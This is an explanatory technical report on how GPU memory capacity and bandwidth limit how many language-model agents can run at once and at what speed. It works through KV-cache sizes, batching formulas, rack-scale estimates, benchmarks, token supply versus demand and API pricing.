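# How memory limits the number of AI agents that can run at once

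## Why generating text depends on memory

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. After training a model, a company can copy the weights to any number of machines at almost no cost, and a single loaded set of weights can serve many separate streams of text at once. Each running stream is an instance, or copy, of the model. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, using tools and building up a record as it goes.

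The number of AI agents that can run at once, and their speed, depend on memory as well as computing power. A model's weights are easy to copy, but every running instance also needs fast memory for its own text so far, and the hardware must read that memory again for each word the instance writes. Many forecasts about AI are based on the ease of copying: if one model can do the work of a skilled employee, its developer can have a hundred thousand such employees as soon as it has the machines. Those machines would also need enough fast memory for every instance.

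### One token through the model

Models read and write tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure but different weights. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and about 70 billion weights. Newer models outperform it, but its dimensions are public and it is still the usual worked example.

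*What is your GPU waiting for?*, a primer from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes how a model processes a token. The token enters as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes through the layers in order. In each layer, an attention mechanism first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the token by itself. For attention, the chip multiplies the vector by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, converts the resulting scores into proportions, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, then feeds that token into the first layer.

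The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The tokens the cache covers are the instance's context. To produce each token, the software reads the weights and the entire KV cache, and adds one new entry to the cache.

The size of an entry follows from the design of the model:

KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

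The 2 stands for one key and one value. Attention runs as several heads in parallel, and the number of KV heads is the number of distinct key-value pairs that each layer keeps for a token. The head dimension is the length of each key or value vector. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with each number stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026) calculates 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A context of 128,000 tokens then takes about 42 GB. According to MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, a prompt of about 64,000 tokens, roughly a 200-page book, needs about 20 GB.

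The weights of the same model take up 140 GB at 16 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), so the caches of four instances with full contexts need more memory than the weights do. The larger Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, has a smaller cache per user relative to its weights, but the caches of a few dozen users still need more memory than the weights. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) puts its cache at 15.75 GB for one user with a 64,000-token context and 504 GB for 32 such users, out of 881 GB including the weights. Newer designs need far fewer bytes per token, but in ordinary attention the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the context.

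### Prefill and decode

When a user submits a prompt, the chip can process all of its tokens in parallel because they are known in advance. This stage, called prefill, builds the KV cache. The next stage, decode, produces output one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before it. An agent alternates between the two stages, because whenever it opens a file or receives a tool result, the new text must go through prefill before the agent can write more.

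The stages load the hardware in opposite ways because they differ in how many calculations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. NVIDIA's B200, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations and read about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second. It must therefore do about 280 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, according to imec. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices involves 1,365 operations per byte, well above that threshold, while multiplying one such matrix by a single vector involves only one.

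Prefill multiplies matrices by matrices, because the chip applies each weight it fetches to every token of the prompt. Decode for a single instance multiplies matrices by vectors. The chip fetches the whole model from memory, uses each weight once, and then fetches the whole model again for the next token.

*How fast can an LLM go?* gives times for Llama 3 70B on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with 8-bit weights. Prefill of a 1,024-token prompt takes at least 36.6 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the weights takes only about 10 milliseconds (69.3 GB at 6.7 TB/s), and the chips can do it while they calculate, so arithmetic usually determines how long prefill takes. But when a prompt shorter than about 295 tokens is processed alone on this hardware, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

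The arithmetic speed of chips has grown faster than their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read their memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They add that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or one of Google's equivalent chips, for language-model inference alone, and that operators often run prefill and decode on different servers.

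### The time for one step

A server does not run decode for one instance at a time. It advances a whole group together, one token each per step, and the number in the group is the batch size. Reiner Pope, who worked on AI chips at Google and now heads the chip start-up MatX, set out a compact model of the time this takes in a blackboard lecture for the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. With the counting conventions of Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, it reads:

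compute time = 2 × B × A ÷ F

memory time = (p × N + B × L × k) ÷ M

step time = the larger of the two

The symbols mean:

- B: the batch size
- A: the active parameters, the weights that take part in processing one token
- N: the total number of weights
- p: the bytes that store each weight
- L: the context length of each instance, in tokens
- k: the KV bytes per token, from the formula above
- F: the arithmetic speed of the hardware, in operations per second (FLOP/s)
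- M: its memory bandwidth, in bytes per second

The factor of 2 reflects the one multiplication and one addition that each active weight requires. The step takes as long as the larger of the two times, not their sum, because chips can fetch data while they calculate. In a dense model such as Llama, every token uses every weight, so A equals N. In a mixture of experts, each token goes through only a few of many sub-networks. Pope cites DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model with about 37 billion active parameters out of some 700 billion.

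*How fast can an LLM go?* gives an example with the same two H100s running 64 instances, each with 1,536 tokens of context and a cache also stored at 8 bits. The weights take up 69.3 GB and the 64 caches take up 16.1 GB. At 6.7 TB/s, the chips need 12.75 milliseconds to read them. By the formula above, the arithmetic for the same step takes only about 2.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the step even with 64 instances.

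Both times are lower bounds, and real systems take longer. In the benchmark results the same article cites, most configurations reached 20 to 50% of the theoretical performance. The model also leaves out two factors that could in principle change the result.

One simplification is that Pope leaves out the arithmetic of attention itself, treating it as small. Erdil's fuller version includes it, and for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens of context it comes to about 340 billion operations per token, more than twice the arithmetic on the weights. Yet the two H100s could do those operations in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while reading the accompanying cache takes about 3 milliseconds, so the simplification does no harm, at least in decode.

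Communication between chips is a more serious omission. A large model occupies several GPUs, which exchange partial results several times in each layer. Erdil argues that for inference at scale, the delay from these exchanges limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B on H100s reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second with about 26 GPUs, and that adding more makes it slower. Davies and colleagues calculate 1,200 tokens per second for 32 chips of a newer type, largely because they assume much faster synchronisation, based on evidence from specialised hardware.

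The dispute is about how fast one instance can run when its operator spends heavily on chips. It matters less for a server running many instances at once. On eight H100s, Erdil's approximation gives a delay of just over 1 millisecond per token for this model, while each GPU takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory.

### The batch size that pays for the weights

The weights appear in the memory time once, however many instances share the step. Serving two instances costs hardly more than serving one, and the saving continues until arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Leaving the caches aside for the moment, that happens when

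p × N ÷ M = 2 × B × A ÷ F

or, solved for the batch size,

B = (p × F ÷ 2M) × (N ÷ A)

The value of the first bracket depends almost entirely on the hardware. It is 295 for an H100 at 8 bits and, from the figures above, about 280 for a B200 at 16 bits. Changing the precision makes little difference because a chip does roughly twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Pope rounds the value to 300 and gives the rule of thumb that the batch should be at least 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope adds that operators use batches two or three times larger in practice because real hardware falls short of the ideal.

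The rule gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For DeepSeek, Pope uses a ratio of 8 and gets a batch of 2,000 to 3,000 instances, but the parameter counts quoted in the same lecture imply a ratio nearer 19, which would put the threshold at about 5,700. The figure of 300 also varies somewhat with the hardware. NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, the generation now in full production, list 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, and with those numbers the formula gives about 460.

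A mixture of experts needs a larger batch because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single instance running alone reads about 3% of the expert weights at each step. With 128 instances, the expected share rises to 98%, according to a formula of Erdil's that assumes the choices are random and even. The server then reads almost the entire model, though each token uses only a small part of it, and only a larger batch can compensate by spreading each read over more tokens.

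Below the threshold, the savings from batching are very large. Pope estimates that serving users one at a time can cost up to a thousand times as much as serving them in a good batch. A big provider can easily fill such a batch. At about 64 steps a second, 2,000 instances produce 128,000 tokens per second, which Pope compares with the hundreds of millions per second that Google has announced for Gemini. Someone who runs a single instance on the same machine pays the full cost of reading the weights.

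### Why batching cannot spread the cache

Dividing the memory time by the batch size gives the memory time per token produced:

p × N ÷ (B × M) + L × k ÷ M

Increasing the batch size B shrinks the weight term but leaves the cache term unchanged, because each instance has its own history and cannot use the keys and values from another conversation. Every additional instance therefore adds a full cache for the chip to read at every step. Patel and Singh state that, as a result, attention during decode stays limited by bandwidth regardless of batch size.

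The time spent on arithmetic and the time spent reading the cache both grow in proportion to the batch, so whichever is longer for one instance is longer for a thousand. The two are equal at a crossover context length of L = 2 × A × M ÷ (F × k). With the H100 figures and an 8-bit cache, that is only about 1,400 tokens for Llama 3 70B, or a couple of pages of text. At any longer context, no batch size can make arithmetic the bottleneck, and at twice the crossover length the arithmetic units can be busy at most half the time. Models with smaller caches have much longer crossover lengths. Pope describes lengths near the crossover as the desirable place to operate, with the chip's arithmetic units and memory bandwidth both fully used.

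A chatbot may answer from a few hundred tokens, but an agent accumulates files, tool results and its own earlier reasoning, and the model has to read all of this from memory again for each token it writes.

### Kinds of memory

Computers have several kinds of memory, and the faster kinds generally hold less. SRAM is on the processor chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor, holds the weights and active caches of most large models. The server's central processors use ordinary DRAM, and solid-state drives use flash.

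| Memory | Example | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Groq 3 LPU, one chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds |
| HBM | Rubin, one GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM | Vera, one central processor | 1,500 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| Flash | one flash card | 4,096 GB | 0.004 TB/s | 17 minutes |

The SRAM row comes from NVIDIA's page on its Groq chips, the DRAM row from Hashrate Index, and the flash row from what Ma and Patterson call a ballpark comparison. The last column is calculated by dividing capacity by speed. Pope estimates about a minute for flash, so faster drives than the one in the table evidently exist, but the differences between tiers are so large that the order stays the same.

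An agent's speed depends on which memory tier holds its cache. Llama's cache at 128,000 tokens is 42 GB, and all of it must be read for each new token. One Rubin GPU can read it from HBM in about 2 milliseconds. Reading it from a Vera processor's DRAM takes 35 milliseconds, so ten instances with caches this size sharing that memory could each write fewer than three tokens a second. Reading it from the flash card takes more than ten seconds per token. SRAM would be extremely fast, but the cache would fill 84 Groq chips.

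The slower tiers are still useful for agents that are not generating text. NVIDIA recommends keeping active caches in HBM, moving the overflow to ordinary DRAM, and using local drives and shared storage for contexts that may be needed again later. An agent waiting an hour for a person's reply does not need to occupy HBM. A company can therefore keep many more agents on hold than it can run at once.

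### Instances, speed and work

Statements about large numbers of AI copies tend to run together how many instances fit in memory, how fast each one writes, and how much they get done. Memory capacity, less the space for the weights, decides how many fit. Speed depends on how many bytes the chips must read at each step. Total output is the number of instances divided by the step time. These can move in different directions on the same machine, as the two H100s with Llama 3 70B show:

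| Context per instance | Instances | Step time | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 tokens | 1 | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 |
| 1,536 tokens | 64 | 12.75 ms | 78 | 5,018 |
| 1,536 tokens | 360 | 23.9 ms | 42 | 15,100 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4 | 22.9 ms | 44 | 175 |

Only the row with 64 instances comes from *How fast can an LLM go?*. The other rows apply the same method to 160 GB of HBM and assume that weights and caches can fill all of it, which is not quite possible on a real server. Going from one instance to 64 slows each one by less than a fifth. The memory is nearly full in both of the last two rows, one with 360 instances and the other with four. Each instance runs at almost the same speed in both, but the 360 instances produce 86 times as much output in total.

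The speeds agree because in both cases the chips read nearly all of their memory once per step. Pope notes that capacity divided by bandwidth, the time a full read takes, has been about 20 milliseconds for many generations of HBM. He compares the steps to trains that leave about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, so a request that just misses one waits for the next. A server whose memory is full therefore gives each instance around 50 tokens a second, whatever the mix of weights and caches.

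The interval has recently shortened. NVIDIA's earlier rack of 72 linked GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, has 13.4 TB of HBM with a bandwidth of 576 TB/s, so reading all of it once takes 23 milliseconds. The Rubin version has 20.7 TB at 1,400 TB/s, which takes 15 milliseconds. From the first rack to the second, the speed of a full rack and the room for instances each rose by more than half, so total output could grow by more than either.

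In a day, the four long-context instances in the table would generate about 15 million tokens and the 64 short-context ones about 430 million. The number of tasks they would finish depends on how many tokens each task takes, and NVIDIA estimates that agentic systems consume up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications.

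## One rack of GPUs serving a trillion-parameter model

Llama 3 70B on two H100s is a small case by current standards. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, applies the same kind of step-time calculation to a trillion-parameter model on a rack of 72 linked GPUs. It then multiplies the result by the number of such racks in the world, using chip counts for the end of 2025.

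The model is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that was then the most capable open model on Epoch's index. It is a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 500 GB. The rack is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which has 13.4 TB of HBM and 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and can perform 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4-bit precision. The weights fill less than 4% of the rack's memory.

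Kimi compresses its keys and values (latent attention) and stores them at 8-bit precision. Each token of context adds about 35 KB to the cache, roughly a ninth of what Llama 3 70B needs at 16 bits. An 8,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 280 MB.

Epoch AI considers three request sizes, each with 1,000 tokens of output. General-use requests have 8,000 tokens of input, a common size in benchmarks. Requests from coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input, and a 128,000-token version represents long coding sessions. Every user must get at least 35 tokens a second, averaged over the whole request, which is about the speed of Moonshot's own service.

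### The time for one batch

The rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to prefill an 8,000-token prompt. Multiplying by the active weights takes about 0.7 milliseconds of that (2 × 32 billion × 8,000 operations, divided by the rack's speed), and attention takes the rest. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.9 milliseconds, however many prompts share the pass, and writing a prompt's cache to memory takes almost no time. So with more than one prompt in the batch, arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

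Decode needs 1,000 passes through the weights to write 1,000 tokens. The rack reads 500 GB in 0.87 milliseconds, so the weights cost 868 milliseconds per answer, and the whole batch shares that cost. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds for 1,000 readings of its own cache. For a batch of B requests, in milliseconds:

prefill arithmetic = B

decode arithmetic = 0.5 × B

decode memory time = 868 + 0.5 × B

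The article first gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per request and then uses 0.5. The difference matters a little below.

### Overlapping prefill with decode

A rack that finished all its prefill before starting decode would leave its memory nearly idle in the first stage and its arithmetic units mostly idle in the second. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill: the software cuts the next batch's prompts into pieces and processes a piece alongside each decode step. The time for a full cycle is then the total arithmetic or the total memory time, whichever is longer:

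cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

With 870 requests, the cycle takes about 1.3 seconds, compared with about 2.2 seconds if the stages ran one after the other. In practice the stages overlap less completely, because every request has its own cache and the software has to run attention separately for prefill and decode. This matters more for long prompts, and Epoch AI allows for it in its final numbers.

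The two expressions are equal at about 870 requests. Each added request raises the rack's output until that point, after which output stays at about 670,000 tokens a second and new requests only slow down the others. The threshold is approximate, and would be nearly 1,100 with 0.3 milliseconds of decode arithmetic.

At 25,000 tokens of input the threshold drops to 130. In decode, a longer context makes memory the bottleneck, but here every request also brings a full prompt for prefill. The arithmetic for prefill grows faster than the prompt, since each token attends to all the tokens before it. At 8,000 tokens a request needs 1 millisecond more arithmetic than cache reading, and a threshold of 130 implies that the gap is almost 7 milliseconds at 25,000.

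### Speculative decoding

The calculation so far assumes that the rack reads the weights and caches once for every token an instance writes. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one reading. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because they are known in advance, like the tokens of a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that match its own predictions, up to the first mismatch. Many newer models have extra prediction layers that do the drafting instead of a separate model.

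Epoch AI estimates that the gain for decode is threefold with the best current implementations. NVIDIA reports the same gain for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with each GPU's output rising from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens a second at 100 tokens a second per user. Prefill gets no faster, so the gain for whole requests is 1.6 to 2 times.

Checking guesses takes arithmetic even when the model rejects them, so the technique raises total output only while memory is the bottleneck. If decode memory time falls to a third, then by the formula above, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 220 requests instead of 870. The maximum output stays the same, but the rack reaches it with fewer users, and each of them gets faster answers.

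### From theory to measured speed

With both techniques included, the theoretical output of a GB200 rack is a little over 600,000 tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts. To find out how far real systems fall short, Epoch AI fitted three corrections to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public set of benchmark results from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, and each step took an extra 5 milliseconds.

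The 30% bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time taken by traffic between GPUs, which has no separate term in the theory. Before the corrections, the theory overestimated measured speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in high-throughput runs. With the corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack is 400,000 tokens a second. This is an extrapolation, because even the largest Kimi runs used far fewer than the rack's 72 GPUs.

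Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, suggest that the estimate has the right order of magnitude. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that four of the newer GB300 racks together produced 2.49 million tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test and 1.56 million in the server test, or about 620,000 and 390,000 per rack. But DeepSeek-R1 is a smaller model than Kimi, and the requests differ.

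### All the Blackwell racks together

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation includes both the GB200 and the GB300. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of HBM and 50% more arithmetic speed than a GB200 rack, but the same bandwidth. Epoch AI counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs, and treats them all as parts of 72-GPU racks, for a total of about 48,000 racks. Together these GPUs provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

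| Input tokens per request | Output of all racks, tokens per second | Streams at 35 tokens per second | Streams per rack | Prefill per rack, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 | 3.3 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 | 3.1 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 | 1.3 million |

Only the output column comes from Epoch's article. The other columns are this report's calculations, made by dividing by 35 and by the number of racks, and by multiplying the number of requests by their length. The stream counts assume that every user gets the minimum speed, so an operator that offers faster service has fewer streams.

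Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens cuts output by a factor of 40, but the amount of prompt text a rack processes falls only by a factor of 2.5. Memory is not full in any of the three cases. The caches of 300 long requests take up 1.3 TB, a tenth of a GB200 rack's HBM. Output falls so much because the rack must process 128 tokens of new prompt for every token it generates. For simplicity, the article models each request as a single turn with a prompt the rack has never processed before.

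### Agents whose context is already in memory

Coding agents mostly send text that the server has already processed. After each tool call, the agent's software resends the whole history with a little new text at the end, and a server that has kept the KV cache only has to process the new text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median pause between requests, mostly to run tools, was 3.84 seconds. According to vLLM (2026), which makes open-source serving software, a median session had 43 turns, and more than 96% of the input could come from the cache.

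Epoch's article has no estimate for this case. The one that follows is the author's derivation from its figures, for agents with 128,000 tokens of context on a GB200 rack:

cache per agent = 128,000 × 35 KB ≈ 4.5 GB

capacity limit = (13.4 TB − 0.5 TB) ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 2,900 agents

The bandwidth limit depends on speed. At 35 tokens a second, each step can last 28.6 milliseconds, and the fixed delay takes 5 of them. In the remaining 23.6 milliseconds, at 30% of its stated bandwidth, the rack can read 4.1 TB. The weights take up 0.5 TB of this, which leaves 3.6 TB for caches:

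bandwidth limit = 3.6 TB ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 800 agents

The rack could hold 2,900 agents, but each would write only about 12 tokens a second. At the minimum speed, it can run about 800, more than twice the 300 streams that Epoch's total implies for single-turn requests of the same length. It can run more agents because their history is already in memory, whereas with single-turn requests the rack uses most of its arithmetic to prefill new prompts. For the 800 agents, attention during decode uses only about a seventh of the arithmetic the rack can deliver.

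Three assumptions could move the figure of 800 a long way:

- **Bandwidth efficiency.** At 60% instead of 30%, the limit would be about 1,700 agents. The fitted 30% includes communication delays that may not grow with the size of the caches, so it may be too pessimistic for long contexts.
- **Context length.** Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, write that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. At 300,000, bandwidth allows about 340 agents and capacity about 1,200.
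- **Model size.** The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues place in the same range as Anthropic's largest models. Its weights take up about 1.5 TB at roughly 4 bits, more than a third of what the rack can read in one step.

Speculative decoding would change the answer more than any of these. If each pass yields three tokens, a pass can last three times as long, and bandwidth then allows about 3,000 agents. Memory capacity becomes the tighter limit, at 2,900. Zhao and Liu argue that the usual analysis misses such cases because it considers only arithmetic and bandwidth. When memory is full, no more requests can join the batch, and the chips may leave both arithmetic and bandwidth partly unused.

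Prefilling the new text that agents bring in would probably limit the rack before it reached 2,900 agents. Even if 96% of a 142,000-token input is in the cache, about 5,700 tokens still need prefill, or 13 for every token of output. If 2,900 agents each write 35 tokens a second, the rack must prefill 1.3 million tokens a second, as much as an average rack processes in the long-context row of the table. These tokens also take more compute than average, because they come at the end of a long context and must attend to all of it. For agents with this traffic, a realistic number is closer to 800 than to 2,900.

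However, agents do not generate tokens all the time. At 35 tokens a second, a 444-token answer takes about 13 seconds, and a tool then runs for about 4 seconds. A rack that can decode for 800 agents at once could therefore serve about 1,000, and it has enough spare HBM to hold the caches of the agents waiting on tools.

### Counts from benchmarks

Two benchmarks published since Epoch's article measure how many agents a system can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding tasks with more and more simultaneous agents until the system misses a target for speed or for the delay before the first token. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, supported 57.5 agents per GPU, or about 4,100 per rack. The older H200 supported 1.4 per GPU. NVIDIA tuned its own racks for the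 test, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warned that a better setup might improve the H200's result.

The 4,100 agents had much shorter contexts than those in the derivation, with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens. The required speed was also slightly lower. NVIDIA lists 30 tokens a second for this tier and Artificial Analysis lists 20, and a quarter of requests may be slower. The 4,100 agents' contexts totaled about 110 million tokens, while the 800 agents in the derivation would have about 100 million. The models and racks are different, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that a Blackwell rack can handle roughly 100 million tokens of context at these speeds.

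The AgentX results show the effect of memory capacity more directly. In one comparison, Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight-GPU B300 and B200 servers. The B300 server had room in HBM for about 43 million tokens of cache, and with 384 sessions running, 91% of the input was already cached there. The B200 server had room for 22 million tokens, and with 196 sessions, only 73% of the input was in HBM and the server fetched nearly 20% from ordinary DRAM.

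A server with eight B300s has 50% more HBM than one with eight B200s but about twice as much room for caches, because the model's weights take up the same amount of memory on both. At 4 bits, the weights take up about 800 GB. Eight B200s have about 1,540 GB, which leaves about 740 GB for caches, and eight B300s have about 2,300 GB, which leaves about 1,500 GB.

Multiplying these results by nine would give roughly 1,800 sessions on 72 B200s and 3,500 on 72 B300s. These numbers are not comparable with the 800, because AgentX counts a session as running while it waits for a tool and sets no minimum speed.

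Both benchmarks depend on servers finding most of each agent's history in the cache, and subagents make that less likely. In 44% of the AgentX sessions, the main agent started at least one subagent, a separate instance with a fresh context that cannot reuse the main agent's cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that subagents arrive in bursts as the number of sessions rises. Their prefill mainly lengthens the wait for the first token and has much less effect on the writing speed afterwards.

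### The Rubin rack

NVIDIA's Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, the same as the GB300 rack. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's bandwidth at 2.8 times Blackwell's. The table below repeats the derivation for all three racks. It leaves out the arithmetic for new text and assumes that Rubin has the same 30% efficiency and 5-millisecond delay, which nobody has yet fitted to measurements.

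| Rack | Capacity limit, agents | Bandwidth limit, one token per pass | Bandwidth limit, three tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,900 | 800 | 3,000 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 4,500 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 4,500 | 2,400 | 8,600 |

The GB300's larger memory doesn't help agents that are already waiting for bandwidth. Rubin raises the bandwidth limit so much that, with speculative decoding, capacity would again be the tighter limit. NVIDIA's own specifications list 1,400 TB/s, about 2.4 times the GB300's bandwidth. Using that figure would lower Rubin's two bandwidth limits to 2,100 and 7,400, but capacity would still be the tighter limit with speculative decoding.

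In early tests, Rubin's gain over Blackwell depended heavily on the speed delivered to each user. The cloud company CoreWeave tested a pre-production Rubin rack on DeepSeek-R1 with 8,000 tokens of input, and Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with current ones for Blackwell. Per megawatt, Rubin's output was about twice that of the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times near 200. The tenfold gain in NVIDIA's headline came from a comparison with a GB200 running software from 2025.

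Rubin's advantage should be larger in long agent sessions than in this test, because long sessions use more memory. In NVIDIA's own AgentX preview, Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300, at 160 tokens a second per user. Multiples like this can grow very large near the highest speed the older system can reach, as Ibarra and colleagues found in the CoreWeave data. The twofold gain at low speeds is a better guide for running as many agents as possible, each at about 35 tokens a second.

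### Supply and demand

Epoch AI made its estimate to compare supply with demand. Google had reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, a count that very likely includes input. With eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 130 million output tokens a second, well under 1% of the 20 billion that the Blackwell racks could produce from short prompts. The newsletter Exponential View puts the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens a second, including both input and output. The racks could handle that too, with short or medium prompts.

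Heavy use by programmers would be harder to supply. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta do, or as much as some engineers at Apple are allowed to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The racks could produce 6 billion a second with 25,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The article concludes that a shortage of computing power is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts.

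The long-context comparison uses different caching assumptions for demand and supply. To convert a spending limit into the upper demand figure in tokens, the article assumes that 80% of input is billed at the lower price for cached text. The supply figure assumes no caching. With 800 cached agents per rack, the 48,000 racks would run about 38 million agents and write 1.3 billion tokens a second, by the author's calculation. This is well above 500 million, but only a third of the highest demand estimate.

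The forecast of a shortage also depends on growth rates. The token counts from Google and Exponential View both rose about tenfold in a year, while the article expects supply to grow 3.4-fold. A narrower count, covering only direct use of Google's models by API customers, has grown more slowly. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to over 10 billion in a quarter, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. At that pace, it would grow roughly fourfold in a year, close to the expected growth in supply.

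Epoch AI calls its demand figures imperfect proxies. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these tokens are, and many tokens probably come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6. The leading closed models may be larger. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly bigger than Kimi, in which case the same racks would produce fewer of its tokens. Smaller models are also improving quickly enough to do work that used to need large ones. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, which companies would reserve for valuable work such as coding, while everyday users move to cheaper models. It notes that Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

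## What API prices show about speed and long contexts

AI companies rarely disclose how large their newest models are or how many instances share a rack, but they publish prices. Developers usually access a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay a set rate per million tokens. In the blackboard lecture that Patel published as *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope infers companies' costs from these prices. He assumes that companies have a reason to charge close to their costs, since a competitor could otherwise undercut them.

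The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, as of early December 2026. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
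| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer prompts | 4.00 | 0.40 | 18.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 |

### Fast and slow service

The lecture starts with the fact that several companies were then offering tokens at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. An older rate card, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, lists a fast mode at $30 for input and $150 for output, then six times the standard rate.

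Pope attributes most of the difference to batch size. In a smaller batch, the chips have fewer caches to read, so each step is shorter. But every step still reads all the weights, and each read serves fewer customers. If a rack costs the same per hour either way, charging six times as much per token covers that cost with a sixth of the usual tokens. Each customer receives tokens 2.5 times as fast, so the rack would serve a fifteenth of the usual number of customers at once.

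Fast modes have become much cheaper since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $16 and $80 for up to 2.5 times the speed, which is only twice the standard price. The GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 gives a rough check on both multiples. It can run about 800 agents with 128,000-token contexts at 35 tokens a second each. At 2.5 times that speed, by the author's calculation, it can run about 140, and its total output falls from 28,000 tokens a second to 12,000, so the break-even price would be about 2.3 times the standard one. Anthropic's models may differ a lot from Kimi, but on this evidence the current premium is close to the added cost of running a smaller batch, and the old premium was well above it.

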